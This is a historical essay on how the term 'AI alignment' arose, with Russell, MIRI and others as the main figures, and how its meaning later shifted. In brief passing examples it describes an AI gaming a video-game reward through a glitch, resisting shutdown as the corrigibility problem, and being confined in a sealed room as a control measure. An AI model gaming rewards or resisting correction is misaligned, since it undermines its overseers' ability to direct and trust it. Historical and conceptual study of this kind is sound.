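FLI used a donation from Elon Musk to fund research on the topics in its list. According to Krakovna's slides *AI Risk Why and How*, FLI had received about 300 applications by March 2015 and awarded grants to 37 teams in July.

Russell's project was called "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning", according to both Krakovna's slides and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) page of the same name. FLI recommended $342,727 for it. The project aimed to build systems that learn what people want by watching them, as people do with one another, in order to "better align the values of those systems with those of humans". Russell was still using his phrase from November 2014, and it still referred to a machine's values.

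MIRI's project, led by Fallenstein, took its title from the December agenda, "Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests". Its summary, in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, describes the problem of ensuring that powerful future systems behave in ways "reliably aligned with human interests", and in the next sentence calls this the "AI alignment problem".

The summary compares the planned work to that of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who in 1903 described a multistage rocket on paper and derived the equation for a rocket's motion under ideal conditions, decades before anyone could build one. Fallenstein's team likewise wanted simple models of machines that don't exist yet, such as one that lets its programmers correct its goals. They also list "ontology identification" among the problems "related to AI alignment". FLI's survey gives the example of a machine that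 is told to get as many human souls as possible into heaven, and later learns enough about the brain to conclude that there are no souls. Its goal then refers to nothing, and it has to find a replacement. The survey puts this problem under "goal stability", so it appeared under two different headings within a year.

If Fallenstein's summary comes unchanged from the application, it could date from as early as March, before Soares's post. But FLI's page doesn't date the summaries, and another entry on it proposes a meeting "in spring 2017", so some of them may have been written well after the first awards. The summary is good evidence of how MIRI described the project, but it can't be reliably dated to a particular month.

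FLI itself used the adjective "aligned" in its press release, Kumar (2015), *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. The release is dated 1 July in its text, but its page gives the publication date as 28 October. A blogger had copied it by 5 July, in *The 37 Artificial Intelligence Projects Elon Musk Is Funding* (2015), so it was out by then. The copy describes Fallenstein's project as being about how to keep the interests of superintelligent systems "aligned with human values".

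The other applicants had their own words for what they wanted from a machine:

| Project | Wording |
|---|---|
| Fallenstein, MIRI | "AI alignment problem" |
| Russell, Berkeley | "better align the values" |
| Christiano | "meaningful oversight" |
| IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory | "robustly remain benevolent" |
| The Hastings Center, on ethics workshops | "demonstrably beneficial, safe, controllable" |
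| A project on programs that write programs | "valid behavior" |

Christiano later became one of the best-known users of "AI alignment". The summary of his entry describes two unsatisfactory options. A person can approve every decision a machine makes, which is safe but becomes slow and expensive as the machine gets better. Or the machine can pursue a goal by itself, which is dangerous if the goal is wrong. Christiano proposed a middle option, in which the machine does what a human operator *would have* done if the operator had been involved.

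A program that answers a manager's email could predict the reply the manager would have written and send that, rather than asking about each message or trying to maximise the number of satisfied correspondents. Christiano saw two difficulties with this approach. The program might predict wrongly and do harm. Some tasks are also too complicated for the operator to judge without help, so even a program that correctly predicted the operator's decision would make a bad one.

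This is work on what others were starting to call alignment, but the summary describes it only in terms of control and oversight. That fits the name of his blog, which was still "AI Control" in February 2016. "Control" also suited the proposal, since the human operator remains the standard for every action and the machine doesn't need a complete account of human values.

### "The AI alignment problem", July 2015

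When MIRI announced its share of the grants on 1 July, it still described the field as "long-term AI safety research". In a fundraising post on 17 July, MIRI (2015) told donors that with $6 million it could have several teams "attacking the AI alignment problem from very different angles". It ended the post by saying that scientists, engineers and policymakers were beginning "to take notice of the AI alignment problem". Yudkowsky would use the same phrase as a title the following spring. MIRI kept adding links to the page until at least 28 August, so confirming that all the wording dates from July would require an archived copy.

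The second of those sentences is a little odd as history. Scientists and policymakers had certainly begun to notice concerns about AI by July 2015, since thousands of newspaper readers had by then heard Musk and Stephen Hawking worry about it. But MIRI was applying its own name to other people's concern, which hardly any of them would have known as "the AI alignment problem".

On 28 July, Soares (2015) appealed to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum in *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*. He contrasts "capabilities research" with "alignment research" and warns that "in the absence of a mature understanding of AI alignment, misspecified goals are likely". He also extends the agenda's example of a machine that looks for a cure for cancer. A system much cleverer than its makers might strip the planet of resources and turn them into computers to understand how proteins behave. It would do so without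 malice, because computers do what people program them to do.

So the phrase "AI alignment" was linked to existential safety within about two months of its first known appearance. Soares presents the disaster as the reason the research matters, but he doesn't define AI alignment as preventing it. He describes the research itself as the technical work of getting a machine to do what its makers meant.

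### Uses outside MIRI

No text from 2015 has turned up in which someone outside MIRI uses the exact phrase. The closest is *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, a page by GiveWell, which advises donors. GiveWell suggests that a philanthropist could fund research into the "goal-alignment of advanced artificial intelligence systems", along with their robustness and predictability. Goal-alignment here is a desirable property that a system lacks if its values are "misaligned with humanity's interests". The page mentions Musk's $10 million donation, so it can't be older than January 2015, but it may have been written after 2015.

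Even this use may not be independent of MIRI. Muehlhauser left MIRI on 1 June 2015 to take a research position at GiveWell. It is unclear whether he had any part in the page, but the two organisations were close enough that a shared word is unsurprising. Russell's "value alignment" is the better example of an outsider's usage, although he too was in touch with MIRI.

Other people may also have used "AI alignment" in 2015. Soares's posts went to LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where hundreds of people discussed these subjects, and a commenter could easily have repeated the phrase the same day. Such a comment would show that the phrase was spreading, but it would count against MIRI's priority only if it came before the end of May.

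### A definition on New Year's Eve

Soares had been using the phrase for seven months when he defined it in MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*. The LessWrong copy (2015) can be dated to 31 December because it opens with a reminder that MIRI's winter fundraiser ends "tonight (31 Dec 15) at midnight".

Soares asks us to imagine people who can fly but have never developed calculus or a theory of gravity, and now want to land on the Moon. Safety engineers make sure that the rocket doesn't explode and that the crew can breathe. Other people choose the landing site, a task he calls target selection. But somebody also has to know how to get the rocket there, and pointing its nose at the Moon won't work. Soares calls this problem "rocket alignment". Its counterpart, AI alignment, is the problem of how anyone could, even in principle, "direct a powerful AI system towards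 a specific goal".

The analogy was also a defence of MIRI's very abstract research. An early theorist might ask how fast to fire a cannonball to make it circle a perfectly round, airless Earth. An engineer would object that nobody launches rockets from cannons. The answer (about 7.9 kilometres a second, just above the ground) is useless as a launch plan, but someone who can't work it out isn't ready to plan a trip to the Moon. MIRI's equivalent was studying how a machine should reason when it hasn't had time to work out all the consequences of what it knows. The standard theories of rational choice assume it has already worked them all out, so they don't describe any machine that people could build.

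Soares proposed a benchmark in which an enormously powerful computer has an internet connection, plenty of money and an automated factory. He thought that if we could program it to reliably make as much diamond as possible, we would have completed a large share of AI alignment research. Nobody would want the result, since the machine might well convert everything within reach into diamond. But it would prove that people could direct a machine at a chosen goal, which Soares thought was most of the difficulty. He added that this wouldn't by itself ensure that advanced AI is "aligned with our goals", so he was still using the word in its older sense too.

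Near the end he hopes that "existing AI alignment teams" will expand, and he counts MIRI, Berkeley and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute among the places that have one. Here "AI alignment" names a field shared by several institutions, though again MIRI is applying the name to the others. He thanks Yudkowsky "for introducing the idea behind this post", but the rocket comparison had already appeared in FLI's July press release, which quoted Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's founders, comparing advanced AI to a rocket that needs steering as well as acceleration.

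### The Arbital page

Yudkowsky's fullest account of the name is on his Arbital page, created on 26 March 2015. In the January 2017 version, he uses "AI alignment theory" as a term for the whole field. He broadly defines AI alignment as the work of building advanced machines with good outcomes, and warns that "advanced" and "good" are placeholders for complicated ideas still under debate. A reader can therefore use the term without settling what a good outcome is. But the definition does require a good outcome, so the diamond machine would be a failure of alignment under it, whereas for Soares it would be mostly a success.

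Yudkowsky credits Russell with coining "value alignment problem" for the main subproblem, which is matching an AI's preferences to "potentially idealized" human ones. "Potentially idealized" means that the AI might need to follow what people would want on reflection rather than what they want now. Russell may have coined the full phrase, but Shapiro and Shachter had already used "value alignment" in 2002.

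He objects to "control problem" as adversarial, and to "AI safety" because alignment should be "an intrinsic part" of building an advanced machine. Russell had used the phrase "intrinsic part" in his 2014 essay.

Surviving older versions of the page show that Yudkowsky's terminology changed. An early version opens by defining a single subject under two names, "Value alignment theory" and "AI alignment theory". A later revision replaced both with "AI alignment" and added the credit to Russell. The rocket image and the objections to rival names seem to be later still, because a version that already has the credit lacks them. This confirms the suspicion that Yudkowsky's many subpages on "value alignment" still use an earlier name for the whole subject.

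The early version, "AI alignment theory", contains the exact phrase. If it dates from the day Yudkowsky created the page, it is two months older than Soares's introduction and would be the earliest known use, but its date has not been established. Yudkowsky's essay for Edge's 2015 question, "The Value Loading Problem", shows only that he was publicly using yet another name around the start of that year.

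### The Stanford talk

On 5 May 2016, Yudkowsky gave his talk "The AI Alignment Problem: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start" at Stanford, in a lecture series run by the university's Symbolic Systems programme. In the abstract, he asks which goals we should give advanced machines, and sets aside the familiar rule that a robot may not injure a human. He asks whether we could get a machine of any degree of power, whose preferences we could specify exactly, to move one strawberry onto a plate safely. The task is trivial for a person, but the hard part for such a machine is doing it without also doing something we would not want.

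People understandably take the talk for the origin of the phrase, because the phrase is in its title, its date is certain, and MIRI put a video, slides and a transcript online. A search for the source of "AI alignment" is far more likely to lead to the talk than to a paragraph about summer workshops in a new director's greeting. In a later post about the talk, Yudkowsky also called the subject a "relatively new field", which can give the impression that he was naming it.

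But Soares's introduction came eleven months before the talk, MIRI's fundraising page used "the AI alignment problem" more than nine months before it, and the definition of 31 December came four months before it. Yudkowsky doesn't claim the talk as the origin either. A footnote in *Nate Soares*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as tracing "AI alignment problem" to their 2014 paper on corrigibility, but the paper's text suggests that this is too early for the exact phrase.

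In his Stanford talk, Yudkowsky used the phrase much as his colleagues had for a year. The slides have a section on "AI alignment subproblems". One of the first slides is headed by a sentence about machines that make high-quality decisions, from Russell's November 2014 essay.

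## What the people involved remember

Yudkowsky has publicly given two different origins for the name "AI alignment." In February 2018, he told the podcaster Sam Harris that he worked on how to make very capable AI do a particular thing without destroying the world as a side effect. He added, "I would call that 'AI alignment,' following Stuart Russell," according to MIRI's transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018).

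In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their 2014 paper "Corrigibility" introduced the term "AI alignment problem". Russell was not an author of that paper.

Other people have given their own versions, mostly in forum comments years after the events.

| Who | When | How close to the events | Origin they give |
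|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, on Arbital | By January 2017 | Took part | Russell coined "value alignment problem" |
| Yudkowsky, to Harris | February 2018 | Took part | He follows Russell |
| Bensinger | 2020 | MIRI employee, perhaps not present | Russell suggested the word to MIRI in 2014 |
| A forum user who had asked Russell | 2020 or later | Reports Russell's answer | Russell did not coin the name |
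| davidad | Late 2020 or later | Reconstructs the history afterwards | Russell's November 2014 essay |
| Christiano | Around 2023 | Adopted the name later | He first met it in Russell's "value alignment" |
| A MIRI commenter, after talking to Yudkowsky | Probably early 2024 | Partly second-hand | Russell proposed "the alignment problem" |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | Took part | The paper "Corrigibility" |

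### The 2025 claim about "Corrigibility"

Yudkowsky and Soares both worked on the paper and are among the people best placed to describe it, but the workshop version doesn't contain the phrase "AI alignment problem". Soares and colleagues use only the adjective "aligned" in that version.

They did name other problems. They call their puzzle about an off button "the shutdown problem" and treat it as a small part of "the greater corrigibility problem". In the conclusion, they describe "the field of corrigibility" as wide open. The opening, where they explain why the work matters, would have been the natural place to name a still larger problem, but they write there only that it is increasingly important for AI systems to "pursue the intended goals".

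The claim is almost certainly wrong about the exact phrase. The October 2014 version could have contained it only if somebody deleted it before the January workshop, during the months when MIRI was adopting the word "alignment". MIRI's agenda drafts also still used "Friendly AI" five days after the paper's release.

Yudkowsky and Soares may have been thinking of MIRI's December agenda, which dates from the same year, has two of the same authors, discusses corrigibility and does define "aligned". This is a guess, but the mistake would be easy to make after 11 years, especially in a passing remark on a page about a different subject. People also tend to apply current names to older events. In the 2018 podcast, Harris described the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 as the first of the "AI safety / alignment discussions" he knew of, although the organisers' phrase was "robust and beneficial".

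The rest of the sentence in the supplement is accurate. Yudkowsky and Soares write there that they had previously called the problem "the friendly AI problem" and that others had called it "the control problem". A footnote points to endnote 8 of the book's fourth chapter for more of the term's history, so the sentence may not be their full account. If that endnote mentions Russell, the 2018 and 2025 versions are more similar than they appear.

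An online encyclopedia already repeats the claim. Its editors attribute the claim to Yudkowsky and Soares but cite the paper itself as a second reference, so a reader could easily think the paper confirms it.

### Did Russell suggest the word to MIRI?

In the 2020 LessWrong discussion, Bensinger recalled that Russell suggested the term "alignment" to MIRI in 2014, before anyone was using it publicly. MIRI then chose "alignment" or "AI alignment" over "value alignment" because it didn't want people to think that value learning (getting a machine to learn what people want) was the whole problem.

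Bensinger also objected that "value alignment" can suggest that people and machines each have values, and that the task is to bring the two sides together, as in a negotiation. In everyday speech, "values" belong mostly to people, while "goals" and "preferences" are more neutral. Yudkowsky had also long used "values" specifically for what humanity truly wants.

Bensinger wrote that Russell made the suggestion to MIRI, not to him personally, so Bensinger may have heard about it from colleagues. The date he gave seems fairly plausible, since a private suggestion that autumn would explain both the change in MIRI's drafts and the wording of Russell's essay.

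Bensinger's account of why MIRI dropped "value" fits the documents less well. Yudkowsky's Arbital page at first used both names for the subject, and a MIRI note from July 2016 still had "Value Alignment" in the title of its second agenda. We would not expect either if MIRI had firmly rejected "value alignment" in 2014. More likely, over about two years, people at MIRI came to prefer the shorter name, and Bensinger's short summary made this sound like a single decision.

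A later comment contains a longer account. Its writer uses "we" for MIRI and had just talked briefly to Yudkowsky about the history. The writer is probably Bensinger again, since he often explained MIRI's terminology on these forums. The exchange probably dates from around early 2024, because the comment mentions "e/acc", an online movement for faster AI development that began in 2022, and a reply cites a grant that the blogger Scott Alexander announced in early 2024.

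In this version, Russell and MIRI were both looking for a replacement for "the Friendly AI problem" in 2014, as the field was becoming established. Neither liked Bostrom's "control problem". Russell proposed "the alignment problem" in conversation, MIRI liked it, and both began to use it in public.

Surprisingly, according to davidad, Russell later settled on "the problem of control", which is in the subtitle of his 2019 book, or "the control problem". He may have changed his mind, or the commenter may have attributed MIRI's dislike of the name to him as well.

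The commenter also showed the account to Soares, who took a quick look and replied that it didn't "quite line up with my recollections" but might be better than nothing. He didn't say which part differed. The comment covers more than twenty years of MIRI's thinking, including why the institute stopped expecting the first advanced AI to work out what all of humanity would want, so his doubts may not have been about Russell. Because Soares was the lead author of the December agenda, his own detailed account of how the word got into it would be more valuable than this one.

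In another comment, someone from MIRI wrote that the institute "coordinated with Stuart Russell to introduce the term", whereas in the other two accounts Russell suggested it. The writer also gave a different reason for the change, which was that "Friendly" made the research sound as if it were only about giving a machine good values.

These versions also differ on what Russell said. If he suggested "value alignment", as Bensinger's 2020 account implies, then someone at MIRI changed it to "AI alignment". If he suggested "the alignment problem", then MIRI only added "AI". "Value alignment" seems likelier, because Russell used "the value alignment problem" in an essay that November, and no known text of his from 2014 has the shorter form. Another participant in the 2020 discussion remembered Yudkowsky saying that Russell had named "the value alignment problem" and that the field's name came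 from this. The participant wondered whether Yudkowsky had made the change.

Yudkowsky's own statements are the best evidence for Russell's role, because he was crediting someone else. He was evidently willing to claim an idea he thought was his. In the conversation where he credited Russell with "AI alignment", Harris asked him whether Bostrom had invented the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Yudkowsky answered that as far as he knew it was his own idea, but that it could still be Bostrom's, and that someone had searched a mailing list's archives for him to find out. However, "following Stuart Russell" could mean that he had adapted Russell's phrase, which would agree with his Arbital page.

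These accounts may all come from one or two people's memory of a single conversation. The people who gave them were colleagues who discussed such things, and the writer of the longer comment relied partly on Yudkowsky, so the accounts aren't all separate confirmations. None of them includes the date of the conversation or who was there.

### Russell's reported denial

Someone who had co-hosted an event where Russell spoke wrote on LessWrong that they had just asked him who coined the term. Russell said he did not coin the name of the problem.

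This one-sentence paraphrase by someone else is the only direct statement from Russell on the subject that has turned up. But the person wrote it down soon after hearing it, and people rarely deny coining a famous phrase when they remember doing so.

We can't tell from the paraphrase which name Russell meant. The documents found so far don't contradict him on either "value alignment" or "AI alignment". "Value alignment" was in print in 2002, and the earliest securely dated use of "AI alignment" is by Soares. Russell has a good claim only to the exact wording "the value alignment problem", since we know of no one who wrote it before his essay.

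So Russell could have suggested the word to MIRI and still have truthfully denied coining the name. This is conjecture, but he might have picked up the word from economists, from Shapiro's work, or from MIRI's own researchers, who were probably already writing "aligned with" in October 2014.

He might also have understood the question to be about "AI alignment", in which case everyone's account could be true. As an invented example, suppose someone at MIRI complained to him in 2014 that "Friendly AI" sounded childish, and he replied that he would call the problem "value alignment". MIRI then shortened the phrase and put "AI" in front. If someone asked him years later whether he had coined "AI alignment", he could honestly say no, even though MIRI's staff would be right that they got the word from him.

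Another possibility is that Russell didn't regard the phrase as the name of the whole field. In slides for a talk at a MIRI colloquium, he uses "Value alignment" as the heading of a single slide, on how a machine can learn what someone values by watching what they do. He jokingly calls this kind of work "probably approximately aligned learning", after "probably approximately correct" learning, a standard theory of when a program can learn from examples. The problem of getting a robot to accept being switched off is on a separate slide.

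Russell may instead have forgotten suggesting the term. MIRI adopted it permanently, but to him the suggestion could have been a passing remark. As davidad points out, Russell never used "alignment" consistently. He later called the problem "robustly beneficial AI", then "provably beneficial AI", before settling on "control".

Russell's readers may not have noticed a new term either. In *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (2017), AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, quotes his phrase "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race", but in its own summary of the argument it writes that advanced AI may not "share human values perfectly".

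There is no record of anyone asking Russell whether he remembers suggesting "alignment" to anyone at MIRI in 2014, which is the question that would help most.

### Recollections from outside MIRI

In a LessWrong comment, Christiano recalled first encountering "alignment" in Russell's "value alignment", and said that as far as he knew, MIRI first used the term in its December agenda. He has first-hand knowledge of how the name spread, but not of how it began. The comment dates from around 2023, judging by his statement that he adopted the name in 2017 and had tried to use it consistently for six years.

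This matches the order in which the two texts came out. But Christiano was describing what he had read, so his memory can't confirm a private conversation between Russell and MIRI. In another comment, he thought he had first seen "aligned" in MIRI's agenda. He may have been distinguishing the adjective from the noun, or been unsure which of two texts from the same few weeks he read first.

He is more reliable about his own change of vocabulary. He says he switched from "AI control" to "AI alignment" at the suggestion of Bensinger and MIRI, who offered "alignment" as a synonym for Bostrom's "control problem". He already knew the word, having used it in the title of a post in November 2016. His account shows that people at MIRI were encouraging others to use the name, which would help explain why so many later uses lead back to MIRI, even if the word itself came from Russell.

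Someone in the 2020 discussion recalled that Yudkowsky had once asked on Facebook for a good word for the field, before anyone called it "alignment". Another participant, Ben Pace, asked for a link, but the thread has not turned up. It could be important because one of the replies might contain "alignment", with a date and a name attached. If the memory is accurate, it also suggests that Yudkowsky didn't yet have a name he was happy with. However, the person may have been remembering a different request. Robert Miles suggested "corrigible" in a Facebook discussion in May 2014, and someone could easily confuse the two requests six years later.

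The most complete history by someone who doesn't claim to have been involved is davidad's. It says the term began with Russell's November 2014 essay, Bensinger picked it up from there, Yudkowsky adopted it in 2015, and Christiano used it in 2016. The order is plausible, but it is doubtful that Bensinger got the term from the essay. He remembered a suggestion that came before any public use, and the essay may have come too late to have caused the change in MIRI's drafts.

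The LessWrong post *Stuart Russell*, which put "AI" in front of Russell's "value alignment problem", may be what davidad had in mind. If Bensinger posted it, he was repeating Russell's phrase in public within weeks of the essay. But he could have first met the word either in the essay or in conversation. Davidad's history also leaves out Soares's use of the exact phrase in May 2015.

The Language Log reader credited the word to Yudkowsky "or at least someone in his circles" because they had first seen it there and had the impression that other groups generally weren't discussing the problem at the time. These were reasonable grounds for a guess, and the reader presented it as one, adding that the change of terminology was hard to search for. The Language Log blogger then accepted the guess as fact, although Yudkowsky had told Harris in 2018 that he was following Russell.

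## What the early uses meant, set against later definitions

Whoever suggested the word, Russell and MIRI were soon using it for different things, and later writers added other meanings. In MIRI's second research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (July 2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues look for ways to keep a learning system's behaviour "aligned with the interests of the operators". The corresponding passage in the first agenda has "human interests", so MIRI had moved from the interests of humanity to those of whoever runs the machine.

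In one example from Taylor and colleagues, researchers ask a system for a plan to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. They would be happy with a plan to rent computers and search through possible remedies, but not with a plan to build robotic laboratories everywhere, which might find the cure quickly while ruining the biosphere. Taylor and colleagues name two obstacles to "AI alignment": writing down the right objective, and building systems that do little harm even when the objective is slightly wrong, for instance systems that stop once they have achieved a goal well enough. So a system with an imperfect goal could still behave in an aligned way.

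They also explain why the problem gets worse as systems improve. A program rewarded for its score in a video game may find a glitch that produces points. A cleverer program is more likely to find the glitch, and so less likely to play the game as its makers intended.

Taylor and colleagues add that systems should act "without posing risks to society at large". But Soares (2017) again spoke only of "operators' goals" when he presented MIRI's work at Google. The MIRI commenter who had talked to Yudkowsky about the history said the change came about because progress in deep learning had convinced MIRI that nobody would have time to work out what all of humanity would want. A more modest plan was to have an AI safely do one very hard job that would stop other AIs from destroying the world, and to leave the rest for later. The practice problem was to make two strawberries that are identical down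 to their cells, with no strange side effects. "Aligned" had come to mean something like "aimable", which is close to how Soares had defined alignment at the end of 2015.

Someone replied that a machine for stopping other people's AI projects is really a superintelligent weapon. The commenter answered that the tasks they had in mind needn't involve force. Still, a machine that its operators can use for any goal is safe only if they choose its goals well, and the commenter granted that the same level of alignment could serve bad ends.

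### Trying to do what the user wants

In April 2018, Christiano published a narrower definition, under which an AI is aligned with an operator if it is *trying* to do what the operator wants. Suppose the AI thinks its operator likes apples and buys some, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano would still call the AI aligned, because it was trying to get what the operator wanted. Learning more about the operator's tastes would make it a better assistant, but not a more aligned one.

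Under this definition, an aligned AI can still do terrible damage. Christiano's list of possible mistakes includes an aligned AI accidentally building an unaligned one. The definition also doesn't count locking a hostile AI in a secure box as alignment, since that doesn't change its motives. Carroll's *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* (December 2018) found no single accepted definition, but picked out Christiano's as one of the simplest that had caught on.

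Another forum user objected that Christiano had moved urgent problems out of "alignment" and into mere "competence". The user argued that an AI that sincerely wants to help might still corrupt our values, by coming up with moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, or by giving people new powers faster than their judgement can keep up. Christiano agreed that a definition is a bad way to settle which research matters most, but he still wanted a word for the narrow problem. He later called it "intent alignment", and used that term when asked what alignment was on AXRP (2021), an interview podcast about AI risk.

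Christiano had earlier used the phrase more loosely. In his *AI alignment topics*, a note about research he wanted to fund, "AI alignment" means building systems that "robustly advance human interests". He then says that the money is for a more specific purpose, which includes reducing existential risk. He would not have needed to add this if alignment had simply meant preventing extinction.

### The word after GPT-3

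David Krueger is an AI professor who, according to his forum profile, started the Statement on AI Risk and now runs a campaign against the race to superintelligence. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, he argues that people invented the term "alignment" for the hard technical problem of existential safety, which is making an AI so aligned with you that you can safely hand things over to it. At the time, most AI researchers doubted that this was a real problem, or thought it silly to speak of a machine's goals at all.

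Krueger thinks GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, changed their minds. It had learned only to predict the next piece of text, so it didn't follow instructions. But if you typed a list of fruits with their French names and stopped after "Apple", it would probably continue with "Pomme". The model could already translate, but it needed training to do so when asked. That training turned it into a product, and researchers began to use "alignment" for getting language models to do what we want.

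According to Krueger, this loses the distinction between a model that fails to do what you want because of its aims and one that fails because it doesn't know how. It also loses the distinction between making a model aligned and being able to tell that you have succeeded. He calls the latter "the assurance problem" and suspects it may be much harder. When a company reports that its model is aligned, he takes this to mean only that the model seems aligned to the company.

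Krueger also separates "intent alignment" (the AI behaves as intended) from "value alignment" (it acts on your values). A translation app needs only intent alignment, but an agent that guesses what you want next and does it needs value alignment, and a small error in its values could matter a great deal if you can't take back the power you gave it. Krueger's "intent alignment" is a little broader than Christiano's, because it covers what a system does as well as what it tries to do.

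Recent writing supports Krueger's complaint that the word now covers many things. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025) treats alignment as "robust reasonable compliance" and contrasts this with loving humanity. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic's staff, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". But it goes well beyond instruction-following and judges values when it compares what Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, would want after much reflection with what a typical human would want. It finds the choice between them close.

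Definitions in academic papers are no more uniform. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that the definitions, where given, were "diverse and often shallow". Some authors wanted to coordinate the objective functions of people and machines, while others gave a broad goal without explaining how to reach it. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines, with no endpoint at which a system is "aligned".

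A LessWrong post of March 2026, *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, makes a complaint much like Krueger's. It argues that the word was coined for minds that might become far more capable than people, and that AI companies now use it for the easier task of making a product do roughly what customers ask. It adds that a system isn't aligned in the original sense if people can use it to write code that breaks another model's safeguards.

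One reader called this standard impossible to meet, because someone might put a well-meaning model in a sealed environment and ask it to write such code to study defences against it. The model could not check the story, and refusing might delay useful safety work. The writer replied that the standard may look unreasonable today, but a lasting defence against strong superintelligence would need it. Another reader pointed out that Anthropic trains its model Claude to refuse or redirect some requests, so "product alignment" is too narrow a term for what at least one company is attempting.

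A footnote to the post credits Russell with coining the term in about 2014. This is a problem for the post's argument, because his essay of that year also covered fairly unintelligent systems.

### How Russell and MIRI came apart

The MIRI commenter traced the disagreement to the older name, "Friendly AI", which Russell and MIRI gradually discovered they had understood differently. Russell thought the problem was how to give a machine good goals that defer to people, while MIRI cared about getting good results by whatever means. *Creating Friendly AI* had already defined friendliness by what a machine does, and MIRI's idea of alignment included tools such as limiting a machine's abilities or isolating it from the outside world.

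A hypothetical machine would poison the water supply if it could, but it is confined to a sealed room and can only send out designs for new antibiotics, which chemists check before anyone makes them. If the checks work, people get the medicine and nobody dies. On the commenter's account, Russell would say that the alignment problem is unsolved because the machine's goals are still bad, while MIRI would count the room and the chemists' checks as alignment work.

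The early documents only partly fit this account. Russell's 2014 essay is about whether a machine's utility function matches human values, but deference comes from his later work, such as the 2016 paper on whether a robot would let a person switch it off. MIRI's side is less clear. The December 2014 agenda defines an aligned system as one that "reliably pursues beneficial goals", which the poisoner in the sealed room does not do. Christiano made this point in the forum argument, saying that the agenda's definition was practically the same as his own. He also thought that Yudkowsky's 2016 talk was about machines with the wrong goals, and that nothing in it suggested a wider meaning.

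The broad definition on Yudkowsky's Arbital page is the best evidence for the commenter's version. Christiano thought this definition was extremely bad. If alignment is whatever makes advanced AI turn out well, it includes AI ethics, sharing the benefits more fairly, and even teaching an AI enough about politics that it doesn't accidentally start a war. Nearly everyone in AI believes their work leads to good outcomes, so nearly everyone could claim to work on alignment. Christiano added that people who define the word this way can hardly complain when its meaning changes.

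His opponent answered that a field can sensibly include only the problems that AI makes much worse or that better AI design could help to solve. This limit would make the definition usable, but the Arbital page doesn't include it.

### With whom, how capable, and for what stakes

| Early use | Aligned with whom | How capable a system | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapiro and Shachter, 2002 | The user who delegates a task | One with "a limited repertoire of percepts and actions" | Whether the user can trust the system with the task |
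| Russell, November 2014 | "the values of the human race" | Any good decision-maker, including fairly unintelligent systems | Irreversible harm to humanity; for weaker systems, practical reasons he doesn't name |
| MIRI's agenda, December 2014 | "human interests" | Smarter than people | Whether superintelligence helps or harms humanity |
| Yudkowsky on Arbital, text of January 2017 | People, perhaps as they would be on reflection | "Advanced agents" | Good outcomes in the real world, "the great civilizational problem" |

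Shapiro and Shachter are the only ones in the table who align a system with a single person, but the "operators" of MIRI's 2016 agenda and the user in Christiano's definition are much closer to their user than to Russell's human race. *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem*, the blog post that found AI researchers usually meant "the user's values", points out that these are preferences, which matter to the person who has them but are not necessarily good. For example, a program that gets a landlord the highest rent the law allows may match the landlord's preferences perfectly while the tenants want something else, and whether the rent is fair is a separate question from what either side wants.

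Teachers now present this ambiguity as part of the subject. Hu (2026) defines the problem in *Value Alignment*, slides for a Stanford course, as designing agents that "will do what we really want them to do". This could mean what the user intends, what the user prefers, or what is in the user's best interest. Hu then reminds the class of "people other than the user" and adds a fourth reading, that an aligned agent does what is morally right.

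The difference in capability changes what makes alignment hard. Shapiro and Shachter's agent may never perceive some of the things its user cares about, so better sensors would generally make it easier to align. MIRI worried about a machine that perceives and understands enough to find loopholes its makers missed. A real system could have both problems, for example a brilliant planner that cannot tell whether a passenger feels sick.

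The stakes rise from an ordinary delegated task to the future of civilization, but none of the four defines alignment as preventing human extinction. Russell and MIRI cared about the problem because of that danger, but they did not include it in their descriptions of an aligned system.

### Did the meaning widen or narrow?

According to Krueger, people first used "alignment" in connection with existential risk, and the term then spread to other things. One could also argue the reverse, that it began as a general term for making machines serve their users and people worried about extinction took it over.

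There is good evidence for Krueger's order in the case of the exact phrase "AI alignment". Every known use from 2015 comes from people at MIRI, which existed to prevent a disaster with superintelligent machines, and Soares tied the phrase to such a disaster in his fundraising appeal that July. Nobody has produced a 2015 example that applies the phrase to something like a thermostat or a film recommendation service.

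But people's fears don't determine what their words mean. Soares counted his diamond machine as mostly a success for alignment, although it might kill everyone. That makes sense only if "AI alignment" meant a technical ability to direct machines, for whatever purpose.

By contrast, early uses of "value alignment" covered ordinary software as well as dangerous AI. Shapiro and Shachter wrote about trust between users and software, and AAAI's contents list puts their paper beside others such as "Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World" and "Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents". Russell's essay covered modest systems as well as dangerous ones. A LessWrong commenter proposed the name "AI goal alignment problem" in 2014 and liked it because it had nothing to do with the fate of humanity.

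However, people could only have narrowed the term if they got it from those who used it generally, and there is no sign that MIRI knew the 2002 paper. McKinlay and colleagues found that papers on value alignment began to appear "in earnest" only around 2015, which doesn't look like a continuous tradition since 2002. They searched one database and followed up references, so they may have missed some older work, but probably not an active field. Russell's essay is the only general use that MIRI is likely to have drawn on, and he was already worried about catastrophe when he wrote it.

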